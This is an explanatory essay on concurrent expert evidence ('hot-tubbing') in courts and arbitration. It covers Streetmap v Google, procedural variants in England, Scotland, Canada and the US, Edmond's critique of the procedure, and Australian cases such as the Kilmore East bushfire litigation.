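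Streetmap ran a website of British maps. In June 2007 Google began showing a small clickable map from Google Maps at the top of the results page when people searched for places, with links to rival maps lower down. Streetmap's visitor numbers fell, and the business went into liquidation in 2009. Its successor claimed that Google had abused a dominant position in online search to favour its own maps. The court assumed for this trial that Google was dominant, so the main question was whether the new display was reasonably likely to have an appreciable effect on competition between online maps. Craig Lonie gave economic evidence for Streetmap and Patrick Smith for Google.

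Roth wrote that the joint session produced "a significant measure of agreement" on the fundamental economic issues, which he did not consider particularly complex. His judgment records several points of agreement, but he did not say which the economists had reached in the session and which beforehand. They agreed that this was not really a case of bundling, in which a company makes customers take one product with another. They used the same definition of unlawful exclusion, and both compared the new display with the version it had replaced, which had links but no map.

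They also agreed that if the new display had shut out competitors, the effect would be as evident at MultiMap, another British map site, as at Streetmap. The judge could therefore test the claim by comparing the two sites. Streetmap's visitor numbers declined after June 2007, but MultiMap's showed no similar downturn.

Roth also asked the economists to imagine a dominant supermarket that reserved its best shelves for its own brands of tea and biscuits. Smith, although he was Google's expert, seemed to accept that this could be an abuse if shelf position was an important way of attracting customers. The economists could therefore agree on much of the principle, but they disputed how much the map's position had mattered in practice.

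The session did not settle that dispute. Smith's written analysis showed that most visitors had not reached Streetmap through Google. In January 2007 the site had 3.6 million visitors but only 951,000 clicks from Google's search results. Most of those clicks seemed to come from people who had searched for Streetmap by name, and such searches never produced Google's map. Streetmap replied that the new display had made people less aware of its brand. To support this, Lonie measured searches for "Streetmap" as a share of all Google searches.

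Interest in maps rises and falls with the seasons, so both economists smoothed the figures by averaging them over 12 months. Lonie averaged each month with the 11 before it, and his graph fell sharply just after June 2007. Smith averaged each month with the six before it and the five after it, and his graph showed the decline accelerating in November and December 2006, before Google introduced the new display. In the hot tub, each insisted that the other's method was wrong.

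Lonie told Smith that he had simply moved the same graph six months to the left. The shift was five months, as the judge described the two methods, but the objection was sound because Smith's average for January 2007 already included the figures for June. An effect of the June change could therefore appear to begin five months before the change. Roth found Lonie's method "clearly more appropriate", and was surprised that two experts with a duty to the court clashed so sharply over how to calculate an average. He also found that each expert had tended to become an advocate for his client.

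Winning this argument did not help Streetmap, because Roth did not think Lonie's graph showed what had caused the decline. As Smith had emphasised, a surge in searches on an unrelated subject would reduce Streetmap's share even if nobody had stopped looking for it. The number of searches for Streetmap by name had stayed flat. Roth also thought damage to a well-known brand would appear gradually, not as a sudden drop. The joint session had tested the averaging method very well, but the method mattered much less than the data.

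By the end of the trial, Streetmap's lawyers had stopped relying on Lonie's graph and turned to an experiment that Google had run in the United States in December 2006, before launching the new display there. Users clicked on the new display 35.6% of the time it appeared, compared with 32.8% for the old version. However, Google had become better at recognising when people wanted a map, so the new display appeared only 70% as often. Smith showed in his oral evidence that the new display therefore produced fewer clicks overall. After Roth adjusted the calculation to exclude clicks on rival maps, 1,000 appearances of the old version produced 295 clicks to Google Maps. The same searches would have produced 700 appearances of the new one and 249 clicks.

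Google also relied on the click rate for the ordinary links below the display, which was almost the same with the new version (29.7%) as with the old (29.3%). But this comparison omitted clicks on the old version's direct links to two rival map sites, which the new version did not have. Including those clicks raised the old figure to 32.6%, which suggested that other websites had lost traffic.

Nobody had put this point to Smith at the trial. Streetmap's lawyers raised it only after seeing a draft of the judgment, and Roth called this "obviously unsatisfactory". He thought the correction was probably right but did not help Streetmap, because the ordinary links led to every kind of website and the experiment had not counted clicks to map sites separately. He ruled for Google, finding that the new display was not reasonably likely to have an appreciable effect on competition and that it would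 have been justified even if it had.

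## How other countries changed the procedure

In an Australian joint session, the judge, the lawyers and the experts may all ask questions, and each judge decides how to divide the time. Other countries adopted joint sessions but changed who asks the questions. In England the judge leads the questioning, and in Canada experts need permission to question each other. In Scotland's first case, the judge kept ordinary cross-examination and added joint sessions. Courts in Singapore and New Zealand have also used the procedure, and a few judges in the United States have tried it.

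### Questions from the judge

After a pilot in Manchester, England adopted concurrent evidence in April 2013 by adding paragraph 11 to Practice Direction 35, which supplements the civil courts' rules on experts. Under the original text, a court could order experts from similar disciplines to testify together and tell the parties to agree an agenda based on the experts' joint statement (the English name for a joint report). That text appears in *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016), a review by the Civil Justice Council, the public body that monitors civil justice in England and Wales.

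On each issue, the judge could first ask the experts in turn for their views, then invite them to comment on each other's answers or question each other directly. The lawyers could ask questions next, but not about matters already fully explored. The direction added that "in general a full cross-examination or re-examination is neither necessary nor appropriate". Re-examination means a lawyer's further questions to the client's own expert. Finally, the judge could summarise the experts' positions and ask them to correct the summary.

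This could greatly reduce the lawyers' part, as it did in *Streetmap v Google*. After Roth questioned the two economists, Streetmap's counsel chose not to cross-examine. Google's counsel tried to, but Roth cut the questioning short because it was repeating the same points. Streetmap's lawyers raised a flaw in Google's click figures too late. A full cross-examination might also have missed it, but by declining to cross-examine, they had passed up a chance to look for it.

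English courts had less to gain from the change than Australian ones. For more than 40 years they had often heard experts in pairs, one discipline at a time, after the ordinary witnesses. Their trials seldom broke off for weeks, so judges rarely had to compare one expert's evidence with a distant memory of another's. Judges also routinely ordered experts to meet and write a joint statement, whether or not they would testify together. Under the current practice direction, published by the Ministry of Justice, the statement must explain any significant change in an expert's opinion. The main gains left were the judge's own questions and live discussion between the experts.

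Preparing those questions takes a lot of work. Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart, who heard construction and technology cases, told a colleague that leading a session put "a huge burden" on the judge, who had to prepare something like cross-examination notes for the experts in every discipline. Another judge told the Civil Justice Council that there was usually time only to skim the reports. The lawyers save little preparation, because they cannot know what the judge will leave out. They also cannot consult their own expert, who is their best adviser, while the expert is giving evidence, even during an adjournment.

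Whoever writes the agenda has some control over the questions. Several English judges preferred to set it themselves because parties tended to list too many issues, either from caution or to give an impressive expert more time in front of the court. The parties may also disagree about the agenda. In a July transcript from the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2020), a lawyer objected to the agenda National Grid had proposed for a joint session. His expert thought it "was not really fit for purpose" and needed a lot of work.

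### Sharing the questions with the lawyers

By 2016 English courts were using several procedures, some of which the 2013 direction did not mention. The Civil Justice Council distinguished four.

| Form | Who asks the questions |
|---|---|
| Back-to-back | The lawyers question one side's expert on an issue, then the other side's expert on the same issue, before moving to the next |
| Judge-led | The judge questions the experts together, and the lawyers follow up |
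| Hybrid | The judge and the lawyers divide the questioning, by issue or by stage |
| Teach-in | Before the experts testify on the dispute, the judge receives a tutorial from an independent expert or from the parties' own experts |

Back-to-back evidence was already common in claims against surveyors and in disputes over repairs at the end of a lease. The judge hears the two experts' answers close together and does not have to prepare any questions. But the lawyers still decide what to ask, and an expert who hears a rival make a mistake has to wait for a lawyer to raise it.

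Edwards-Stuart designed a hybrid procedure for *Fluor v ZPMC*, a case about the steel piles for an offshore wind farm. His January 2016 order covered experts in welding, metallurgy and non-destructive testing (checking metal for flaws without damaging it). In each discipline, the judge would first ask the two experts to summarise their opinions on every topic and explain where they differed. The lawyers would then cross-examine them. Finally, the judge would ask each expert to identify the real point in dispute and explain why the other expert was wrong. Each discipline would get three and a half hours of joint questioning and four hours of cross-examination, split equally between the two sides. The last stage let the experts respond to anything the lawyers had uncovered and let the judge check whether it mattered.

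*Re N* was a 2015 case about whether to continue life-sustaining treatment for a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis. The lawyers asked the questions, but while one doctor was in the witness box, the others could interrupt from their seats if they disagreed, and the court treated what they said as sworn evidence. Mr Justice Hayden thought this procedure encouraged genuine agreement and "discouraged posturing". The doctors could challenge each other immediately, without the judge having to work out what to ask them.

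The direction changed at the end of November 2017, according to Bond Solon's *Amendments to CPR Practice Direction 35.11*. Courts can now order joint questioning for only part of the expert evidence and hear the rest another way, such as back-to-back. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the new text uses "concurrent expert evidence" only for joint questioning, whereas the Civil Justice Council had also used it for back-to-back evidence.

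The amendment also strengthened the lawyers' position. The judge now "will" invite their questions, which may test an expert's view, clarify it, or cover something the judge left out. The amendment also removed the statement that full cross-examination is generally unnecessary, which the Civil Justice Council's draft had kept. This brought the text closer to what some courts were already doing, since between 23% and 33% of each group the council surveyed (judges, lawyers and experts) reported full cross-examination after the judge's questions. *All in together* (Doran, 2017) reports that the committee that writes the rules had also been cautious about the procedure and wanted safeguards for fairness.

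One lawyer had complained to the council that joint sessions let "very poor experts off the hook", but this does not always happen. *Stephen Clarke's case notes* describes a dispute about an English museum in which an architect testified in a hot tub alongside an engineer, and the judge found the architect "almost wholly unimpressive". But an expert's honesty or qualifications are awkward to discuss among colleagues. The council proposed that judges should generally avoid a joint session if a party intended a serious challenge to either, or should leave that challenge to ordinary cross-examination and hear the experts jointly on other issues.

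### SSE v Hochtief

The first Scottish civil case to use concurrent evidence was also one of the country's longest. *SSE v Hochtief* concerned the 2009 collapse of a water tunnel at the Glendoe hydroelectric scheme near Fort Augustus, shortly after the scheme began operating. The energy company SSE claimed £130 million from Hochtief, the contractor that had designed and built the tunnel. The trial took 87 days, according to Scottish Legal News' *Light at the end of the tunnel in ‘hot tubbing’ case*. Doran gives 91, perhaps counting the four days of closing submissions.

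The court received 73,000 documents and heard 19 experts and 46 other witnesses. Lord Woolman held three joint sessions. One lasted two days and involved seven experts, who sat in the jury box and shared a single microphone. He followed the English direction and also drew on training videos from New South Wales. The lawyers agreed the topics in advance. Woolman asked one expert to explain a position, then invited the others to join in and question each other. The lawyers then asked follow-up questions.

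Woolman used joint sessions in addition to cross-examination, whereas the English direction of the time used them to replace it. Under his procedure, both sides could still test the experts fully, which met lawyers' main objection but gave up some of the possible time savings. In his judgment, Woolman called the exercise "extremely valuable" because he heard competing opinions together instead of weeks apart, and each expert had to "crystallise" a position. He found it most useful for narrow technical disputes, and less useful where the experts had little common ground or the detail became too great.

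Doran, whose firm acted for Hochtief, also recommends wider use. SSE lost its main claim at trial but won on appeal by two votes to one. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *SSE wins appeal over £107m tunnel collapse claim* (2018), the majority held that the construction contract placed the risk of the collapse on the contractor. Since the judges decided the appeal largely on the contract, the outcome provides little evidence of how well the joint sessions had clarified the geology.

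### Permission and consent

Canada's *Federal Courts Rules* control the experts more tightly. A judge may require experts to testify as a panel, usually after the ordinary witnesses. The experts give their views, and the judge can direct them to comment on each other's, but they need the court's permission to ask each other questions. The lawyers then cross-examine in the order the judge sets. According to the Canadian Forum on Civil Justice, the government said when it proposed these rules that requiring permission was meant to keep the evidence orderly.

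The restriction should prevent an argumentative expert from taking over the session. But it also means an expert needs the judge's permission to pursue an evasive answer, and the judge may not yet understand why the question matters. The rules published by the Government of Canada also let the parties and their lawyers attend the experts' conference before trial unless the parties agree to stay away, whereas Australian courts usually keep the lawyers out.

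The Canadian federal rules do not require the parties' consent to a panel. England required consent during the Manchester pilot but dropped this in 2013. An English judge may now order a joint session as late as the trial. Judge Waksman, who led the pilot, thought a late order might be necessary to "impose order on chaotic expert evidence". The Civil Justice Council wanted judges to hear from the parties first, since an order could restrict cross-examination.

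Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal also makes the decision itself, treating the parties' views as one factor among several. Its current direction, which replaced one from 2024, lets it use joint sessions for any kind of expert evidence if more than one party calls experts. The tribunal prefers experts to attend in person. The direction requires experts to identify any AI-generated content in their reports, name the program and certify that they have personally checked the content. In August 2026 the tribunal's president signed a companion direction on generative AI, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings* (2026).

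Ontario may adopt much of the preparation for a joint session. *Proposed Changes To The Rules For Expert Witnesses* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght, describes reforms under discussion that would make conferences between experts standard. All other witnesses would testify before the experts, who, the firm says, would then concentrate on the points they still disputed. An Ontario judge could therefore gain some of the benefits of comparing experts while lawyers continued to question each one separately.

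### American juries and party control

Some American judges have used concurrent evidence without a federal rule written for it. *Concurrent Expert Evidence in U.S. Toxic Harms Cases and Civil Cases*, by the Sydney barrister Adam Butt, lists examples. The United States Tax Court, which has no juries, used the procedure in *Rovakat* (2011) and *Crimi* (2013). Federal trial judges have used it in several other cases, including litigation in Ohio over welding fumes, where Judge Kathleen O'Malley called it "extremely valuable and enlightening" in 2005. Butt argues that the existing rules already allow the procedure, but he would like it written into them.

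Butt also interviewed six federal judges, all of whom were keen to use or try the procedure. One of them, Jack Weinstein, began using it after the interview. Six interested judges cannot represent the federal judiciary, and Butt advocates the procedure, but the interviews suggest that the obstacle is not simply judicial hostility.

Butt attributes the slow progress mainly to civil juries, together with strong adversarial traditions. In a trial without a jury, judges question experts to understand evidence they will have to weigh. In front of a jury, the same questions may seem to show which expert the judge believes. A judge who questions experts also takes over work that American lawyers regard as theirs, such as deciding which weakness to expose first and when to stop.

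Butt therefore suggests using joint sessions at stages that a judge decides alone, such as requests for an injunction, decisions about whether a case can proceed as a class action, and *Daubert* hearings, at which a federal judge decides whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. This avoids the difficulty with jurors, but if the judge admits both experts after a joint hearing and they then testify separately at trial, the jury will learn of a weakness found at the hearing only if somebody exposes it again.

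American judges also use partial substitutes that let the lawyers keep control of the trial. Some require the experts to testify back-to-back. In large groups of related lawsuits, some hold "science days" to learn the subject before the main disputes over the evidence, much like the English teach-in.

### Criminal trials

Australian courts have used concurrent evidence in some criminal cases, generally with the consent of both sides and without a jury. Butt mentions trials before a judge alone, minor cases before magistrates, and hearings about whether to admit evidence. Rachel Pepper, a judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, has said that juries now hear concurrent evidence too, although Rares's objection about jurors' questions still applies.

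The deeper objections concern the presumption of innocence and the burden of proof. In a civil dispute, a judge can reasonably ask each expert which explanation of what happened is better. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its explanation, and the defence can win by showing it has not. Suppose a defence expert says a laboratory's test cannot identify the poison in a blood sample. In a joint session, the prosecution's expert could ask which test would identify it, or what else might explain the symptoms. Both are good scientific questions, but the answers might help the prosecution fill a gap in its case.

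A conference before trial could do so even earlier, while the laboratory still had time to run the better test. The experts might also agree on a point that the defendant had a right to make the prosecution prove. The duty to consider the other side's facts, which makes joint sessions useful in civil cases, is therefore a risk for a defendant. Requiring consent deals with much of the problem, as long as the defendant understands what the expert may be asked and the court does not treat refusal as a sign of weakness.

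### Decision-makers who know the subject

Concurrent evidence has spread further in international arbitration, where the parties submit their dispute to private arbitrators instead of a court. Arbitrators and lawyers usually call it witness conferencing. Butt cites a 2012 survey by the law firm White & Case in which 60% of respondents had used it with experts in the previous five years, and 62% thought arbitrations should use it more often. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, published guidelines on it in 2019. These include model directions for sessions led by the arbitrators, the lawyers or the witnesses themselves, so the parties can settle before the hearing who will control the questions.

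The Civil Justice Council suggested two reasons why arbitrators may lead the questioning better than judges. Parties sometimes choose an arbitrator with technical training, who may notice that an engineer has used the wrong load or that two experts are using the same term in different senses. Arbitrators also depend on their reputation for future appointments, which gives them a commercial reason to prepare thoroughly. Both reasons are plausible, but the council did not compare the questions that arbitrators and judges asked.

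Specialist courts can get some of the same advantage. The Competition Appeal Tribunal usually includes an economist on the panel when a case raises difficult economic issues. Other judges can arrange a teach-in, as Mr Justice Birss did in a 2016 patent case, *Electromagnetic Geoservices v Petroleum Geo-Services*. A neutral scientific adviser spent a day teaching him about five technical topics, without being told the specific issues in dispute. The judge said that otherwise he would have needed much more time to read into the case and the trial would have had to go more slowly.

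The parties and their lawyers did not attend Birss's tutorial, although they received the papers afterwards. If the adviser had given him a mistaken impression in conversation, they might not have known to correct it. Parties would have the same difficulty with a technically trained arbitrator who relied on an outdated assumption without mentioning it. Waksman suggested that the parties' own experts could teach the judge instead, under oath and with the lawyers present. This might cost less than hiring another expert, and each expert could correct the other's lesson before the judge relied on it.

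## How joint questioning exposes weak analysis, and when it fails to

Supporters of concurrent evidence believe experts can find flaws in each other's work that a lawyer or judge would miss. An expert may know better than a lawyer what to ask, and can contradict a bad answer as soon as a rival gives it. Experts who sit together can also answer questions using the same assumptions, and they may be less likely to exaggerate in front of someone who would notice. A skilled cross-examiner with a good adviser can already do part of this, so the benefit of concurrent evidence is only what it adds to cross-examination.

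### What a rival expert can add

An expert may see at once that a rival has used the wrong test or answered an easier question than the one the lawyer asked. In a traditional trial, an expert adviser can help the lawyer prepare questions, then sit in court and pass notes. This works well for flaws in a written report, which the adviser can study for weeks, but less well for an unexpected answer, because the adviser has to explain the problem to the lawyer while the questioning continues. Barristers in the Kilmore East bushfire litigation, a very large Australian case, found joint sessions useful for this reason. According to Butt, their experts sometimes caught weak answers that the barristers might have missed, and one barrister called the procedure a "good insurance policy for counsel".

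Experts are usually less skilled than lawyers at pressing a point. A good cross-examiner rules out the likely excuses before asking the damaging question, then repeats it until the witness answers. An expert may raise the right objection but let the rival avoid answering it. A joint session loses much of its value if the lawyer cannot follow up on the expert's objections.

Immediate contradiction also makes it harder for an expert to hide behind jargon. Rares adds that it saves lawyers from pursuing false leads when they mistake a difficult answer for an evasive one.

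Without a joint session, a lawyer can still call a second expert to contradict the first expert's answer later, or within hours if the court hears the experts back-to-back, but by then the first expert has usually left the witness box and cannot respond. In a joint session, the judge can hear the objection, the reply, and the answer to the reply, and often needs all three to tell whether the objection was sound.

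Because of this speed, experts in a hot tub cannot listen to a rival's evidence and think overnight about how to respond, as an article in the Solicitors Journal points out. Some errors emerge only when somebody checks a calculation. In *Streetmap v Google*, for example, nobody raised the omission from Google's click figures until the judge had drafted his judgment. At Kilmore East, the judge sat with two assessors, specialists who helped him with the most complicated evidence. The assessors sometimes asked questions that the experts had to take away and answer the next day.

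A joint session also makes it easier to have both experts answer on the same assumptions. In cross-examination, a lawyer can ask an expert to assume that the lawyer's client is right about the facts. But each lawyer decides which assumptions to test and how to word the question, so the experts may still answer different questions.

In *Re Baby X*, a 2011 English case about the care of a disabled child, the judge avoided this by asking all three experts the same questions on each topic. The Civil Justice Council quotes his praise for the coherence of the resulting evidence. Rares recalls a pharmaceutical case in which the experts explained their differences on a shared whiteboard. Each used a different coloured marker to draw molecular structures or add to a colleague's drawing.

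Comparing answers in this way depends less on the experts than the other uses of a joint session do. They do not have to be good questioners or criticise a colleague, and the judge can put the same question even to an expert who is determined not to concede anything.

Deterrence is harder to assess. Heerey wrote that moving a witness out of the party's camp and next to a respected colleague "tends to reduce the level of partisanship". Rares finds experts more precise when they sit beside someone who understands exactly what they are saying. *Expert evidence*, by the law firm Fenwick Elliott, similarly states that experts know the colleague beside them is likely to pick up any mistake.

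But an expert in a traditional trial also knows that a rival will read the report and advise the cross-examiner. Seating the two experts together strengthens the deterrent only if the expert thinks that the rival is more likely to speak up or that a colleague's criticism will do more damage than a lawyer's. No one can observe the exaggerations that an expert decided against, but the failures are easier to find. In *Seven Network v News*, a case about the rights to televise Australian football, the judge thought one expert tended to argue the case for Telstra, one of the companies Seven had sued, even though other experts were taking part.

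### Edmond's argument and the replies

Edmond accepts that joint sessions can improve communication and help judges understand the evidence, provided that lawyers can still cross-examine vigorously. In *Merton and the Hot Tub* he attacks the more ambitious claim that experts become less partisan once the court frees them from the lawyers.

Edmond's first premise is that the judges who promoted the procedure relied on an idealised picture of scientists. Their speeches described a cooperative discussion among professionals who wanted to help the court find the truth. Edmond sees this as a version of the "ethos of science" that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942, in which scientists judge claims by the same standards regardless of who makes them, share their results, put personal interests aside and question everything. Edmond thinks the judges borrowed these norms without realising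 it and treated them as a timeless description of how scientists behave.

The second premise is that many scientists do not behave like this. In the early 1970s Ian Mitroff studied scientists working with NASA and found that they routinely broke Merton's norms. Some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and held on to pet theories despite contrary evidence, without losing their colleagues' respect. Edmond also doubts that the presence of peers does much to discipline experts. When leading medical journals became worried about commercial influence on research, they required authors to disclose sponsors and conflicts of interest and to register clinical trials in advance, rather than adding more peer review.

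Edmond also writes that parties often choose experts because they already hold certain assumptions or prefer certain methods. These experts may be entirely sincere, so neither a code of conduct nor a colleague whose views they have probably rejected before gives them a reason to change their minds. He suspects this selection matters far more than any later pressure from the lawyers.

Finally, Edmond points out that opposing experts often sat in the courtroom during traditional trials and could read each other's reports and the transcript. A joint session moves them a few yards and lets them respond the same day instead of a day or a week later. He doubts that this would noticeably change how they behave.

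These premises make a strong case against expecting experts to become impartial. They do less to undermine the claim that experts expose each other's errors, because experts can do that without being disinterested. A scientist who resents criticism and clings to a theory has good reason to look for flaws in a rival's. Some of the experts Edmond interviewed liked joint sessions because the format let them expose an incompetent opponent. The example of the medical journals is also weaker than it looks, since the journals kept peer review when they added disclosure.

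The remark about a few yards leaves out that an expert in the hot tub can speak, while an adviser in the public seats can only pass a note. The premise about selection is much harder to answer. If a party has shopped for its expert in the way Jessel described, the judge learns nothing from a joint session about the experts that party rejected. The judge can ask how many people in the field share an opinion, but the answer will come from the same two witnesses.

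Edmond was answering arguments that McClellan and Heerey had already made. McClellan thought that a skilful lawyer could distort an expert's opinion, and that a judge who heard experts explain themselves and question each other was far better placed to choose between them. This is his best point, and it does not depend on an idealised view of science. He also compared the procedure to a medical emergency, in which doctors share and debate their opinions before a senior colleague decides what to do. That comparison is too favourable to the courtroom, because the doctors all want the same patient to recover and the person who decides is a doctor.

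Rares, writing later, offers a more realistic basis for the procedure. He expects experts to be careful because they value their reputations and know that the person beside them can expose a bad answer. This could be true of vain and competitive experts, though it still depends on the rival speaking up. He answers Edmond by name only on a narrower point. Edmond had warned against relying on experts who praised the procedure to judges, because judges have power over witnesses. Rares agreed that caution was appropriate but "not determinative". He had also heard experts praise the procedure when he was a barrister and had no such power, although only in two cases.

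### Concessions, a brawl and a stalemate

Three New South Wales judgments show how differently joint sessions can turn out. In *Halverson v Dobler*, Kurt Halverson sued his doctor after a cardiac arrest in February 2001 left him with catastrophic brain damage. The main question was whether the doctor's failure to perform an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, was negligent and had caused the injury. McClellan heard general practitioners and cardiologists in joint sessions and gave judgment in 2006. The law firm Barry Nilsson's *Medical negligence* (2011) reports that the court found the doctor in breach of his duty.

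McClellan found the cardiologists' discussion highly productive, although they still disagreed on critical issues. He attributed their disagreement to a genuine difference of opinion about what to conclude from the known facts. Among the general practitioners, he found Dr Mackey the most helpful. Dr Bunker also impressed him by making "reasonable and appropriate concessions" that qualified his original position, which McClellan said Drs Ford and Walsh had not always done.

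Edmond objects that a willingness to concede may help a judge choose between experts but does not show that their opinions are reliable. An expert can concede minor points and still be wrong about the main one, and an expert who concedes nothing may be right. If judges reward concessions, experienced witnesses will learn to make a few minor ones. This criticism is fair when concessions are treated as a sign of character. They are better evidence when a rival expert has given a good reason for them, because the judge can then check whether the conclusion still holds without the conceded point.

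In *Perpetual Trustees Victoria v Ford* (2008), Justice Harrison wrote that the joint session had degenerated into an "interdisciplinary brawl" and had served only to highlight how unlikely the experts were to agree on important issues. The mix of disciplines may help to explain what went wrong. Experts from different fields can disagree about what counts as evidence, so a criticism that would embarrass someone in the critic's own field may seem irrelevant to an expert from another.

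*Jetset Properties v Eurobodalla Shire Council*, a 2007 decision of the Land and Environment Court, was more of a stalemate. Two sets of experts had used different methods and data to reach different conclusions, and each thought the other's methods and data were useless. The judge detected "no hint of recognition on either side of the professional competence of the other".

None of the judges could compare the joint session with a traditional hearing of the same evidence, so the cases don't establish that the procedure succeeded in *Halverson* or failed in the other two. Cross-examination might have produced the same result in *Jetset*, or a worse one. *Halverson* also had unusual advantages, as Edmond notes, because the judge was the leading proponent of concurrent evidence and had long experience of it.

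The cases suggest that a rival's criticism is likely to be useful when the experts share a standard for judging it. The general practitioners in *Halverson* were discussing how a competent member of their own profession would have treated a patient, so one of them could recognise that another had a point. In *Jetset* the experts apparently had no such standard, so each could dismiss the other's criticism along with the method behind it. Rares similarly thinks concurrent evidence is unlikely to help in a patent case that depends entirely on conflicts within a field, where the judge may do better to sit with an assessor.

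### The Kilmore East bushfires

The largest test of concurrent evidence followed the Black Saturday fires in Victoria in February 2009, which killed 173 people, 119 of them in the Kilmore East area. Thousands of people sued the state government, the electricity distributor and the company that managed its power lines, alleging, among other things, that they had failed to maintain the line that started the Kilmore East fire. The trial lasted 208 days, and the parties settled for A$494 million in December 2014, just before Justice Jack Forrest was due to give judgment.

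Forty experts gave evidence, in fields ranging from metallurgy to the behaviour of fire. Forrest held six joint sessions of two to nine experts each. On each topic, the experts could make an opening statement before the lawyers cross-examined them. They could then question each other or expand on their answers. Simon McKenzie studied the case with the court's support. Participants told him that some of the unusual procedures, such as letting the assessors question the experts, had helped everyone understand the evidence (McKenzie 2016, in *Black Saturday*). Butt, who favours the procedure and draws on the same interviews, reports that one expert credited it with getting rid of "really bad science".

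Before the trial, Forrest had to decide how to group the experts for their private conferences. The plaintiffs wanted six broad topics, while the first defendant wanted 14 narrower ones. Forrest chose the narrower topics, partly to stop one side from outnumbering the other. MTECC's *How to Shop*, published by a group of Melbourne barristers, explains the reasoning: expert evidence is not a "battle of numbers", and narrower conferences would generally avoid an imbalance.

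An imbalance in the number of experts matters because a party that can afford four can make an opinion look widely shared when it has only paid more people to express it. Three experts can also give three different answers to a criticism while a lone opponent is still dealing with the first. But some participants complained that dividing the work so finely was artificial and occasionally left the best expert on a question out of the room. For example, if a mistake about vibration mattered only because of its effect on the metal, the experts who could have recognised its importance might have been meeting separately.

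A joint session can have too many experts even when it is run fairly. Forrest found eight or nine "very difficult" to control and preferred three or four. In *Seven Network v News*, the judge decided six competition experts were too many for a joint session, according to Thomson Reuters' *Jackson LJ Gives Speech on Hot-Tubbing*, although Edmond puts more weight on the respondents' resistance to the idea. In later litigation between Apple and Samsung, another Federal Court judge heard many experts by taking them one group at a time, so the number questioned together is probably a bigger problem than the total number in the case.

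Forrest did not think that one expert could dominate a session, because each could make opening and closing statements and question the others, and he intervened when necessary. Associate Justice Zammit, who chaired some of the private conferences, was more concerned. Experts sometimes formed teams along party lines, and they differed in seniority and persuasiveness. When she left the room, power struggles often surfaced and the experts got less done. The two accounts are consistent, since both describe experts behaving well under a firm chair, but Zammit's suggests that the good behaviour owes much to the chair. A judge may also find it hard to recognise domination in court, because a junior expert who has given up arguing looks much like one who agrees.

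Jim Delany, a barrister from Victoria, Australia, was one of the better-informed critics. He discussed the case in a 2016 speech subtitled "Approach with Caution". Sir Rupert Jackson, the judge whose review of litigation costs led England to adopt concurrent evidence, responded at the same conference in a speech published as *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2016). Jackson reports Delany's complaint that advocates lose control over how they present an important part of their case. Delany conceded that the hot tub "can be very effective" if everyone does their job properly.

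Jackson treated this as a significant concession, but the condition is hard to meet. Courts need a way to test expert evidence mainly because some experts do not do their job properly. Losing control of the questioning can also weaken a lawyer's challenge. A lawyer may have planned to establish three facts before confronting the expert with a contradiction, but an open discussion can reveal it early, while the expert can still explain it away. However, lawyers also use their control to keep inconvenient subjects from being discussed, and a judge has no reason to protect that.

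McKenzie heard a different complaint, that it was unclear how the parties had briefed their experts. Managing the joint session well cannot fix this, because a rival expert can criticise an answer without knowing that the other never received an important document, or that the client's lawyers chose which tests to commission.

### How flaws stay hidden

The economist Henry Ergas feared that confident and assertive experts would dominate joint sessions whatever the quality of their analysis. He added that lack of time could keep the discussion superficial. An article in Building raises the same concern about arbitration, where a party with a "less bullish" expert may not have a fair chance against a strong advocate. Cross-examination gives a shy expert some protection, because a lawyer challenges the opposing expert and the shy expert only has to answer questions.

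Rares replies that he knows of no case in which an expert felt overborne, though he accepts that people rarely explain in public why they performed badly. He also notes that judges have to guard against charm in any trial. Australia's High Court has told them to rely as far as possible on documents, established facts and the logic of events, and less on how a witness appears. That is good advice, but it is hardest to follow when the judge cannot assess the technical argument, which is also when a confident manner is most persuasive.

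An expert who is too polite to challenge a colleague can leave a flaw hidden as effectively as a domineering one. Some of Edmond's interviewees were reluctant to make such challenges, and a joint session can easily encourage that reluctance. Raymond Finkelstein, a former Federal Court judge, told Butt that an informal setting makes witnesses less defensive and more willing to deal with the issues. Fenwick Elliott see a risk in this informality because a relaxed expert may concede too easily. Both could be right, since an expert at ease may admit a real mistake or may let a doubtful claim pass to keep the conversation pleasant.

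If the experts do not challenge each other, the judge or the lawyers must. Finkelstein said the process "necessarily assumes a great deal of pre-reading" by the judge. At Kilmore East, Forrest had questionnaires as well as joint reports to help him identify the important issues before each session. A judge who has only skimmed the reports may not notice that the experts have skipped a disputed point, or that a fluent reply did not address the objection. Traditional cross-examination is less vulnerable to this because the lawyers have prepared the questions and have a client who wants them asked.

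For the same reason, restricting cross-examination after a discussion that seemed thorough is risky. Geoffrey Davies, the former Queensland appeal judge, worried that a joint session could leave the judge with two convincing but opposed opinions from equally qualified experts, neither of whom had been shaken. Some disputes will end like this under any procedure. But an expert who has explained an opinion well may not have had to defend its weakest assumption, and a rival who relies on the same assumption has no reason to attack it.

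A rival expert can point out a wrong calculation, but is unlikely to know that the witness took the opposite view in an earlier case or discussed the desired answer with the client. The lawyers may have documents that prove it. This is a further reason to leave challenges to a witness's honesty to ordinary cross-examination, where no colleague can offer an innocent explanation before the witness has answered.

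Other experts can help judge an expert's competence, but a joint session may be too late to deal with a lack of it. In *Morrison and Repatriation Commission*, a 2006 tribunal case, one party relied on an expert with limited knowledge of the relevant medical specialty. According to Edmond, this seemed to cause confusion that the concurrent evidence did not reduce. Forrest avoided some of this problem at Kilmore East by ruling on the experts' qualifications before the joint sessions began.

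### Agreement, intelligibility and accuracy

Judges who praise concurrent evidence often mention that it helped them understand the dispute better or that the experts agreed on more than expected, but either can happen without the other. In *Rezk and Australian Postal Corporation*, a 2005 tribunal case, two doctors gave evidence together and neither changed his diagnosis. The session clarified some elements of the disagreement, but the tribunal still had to decide which doctor was right, and the session had not made that decision easier. Experts can also agree on a conclusion and leave the judge with little idea of how they reached it.

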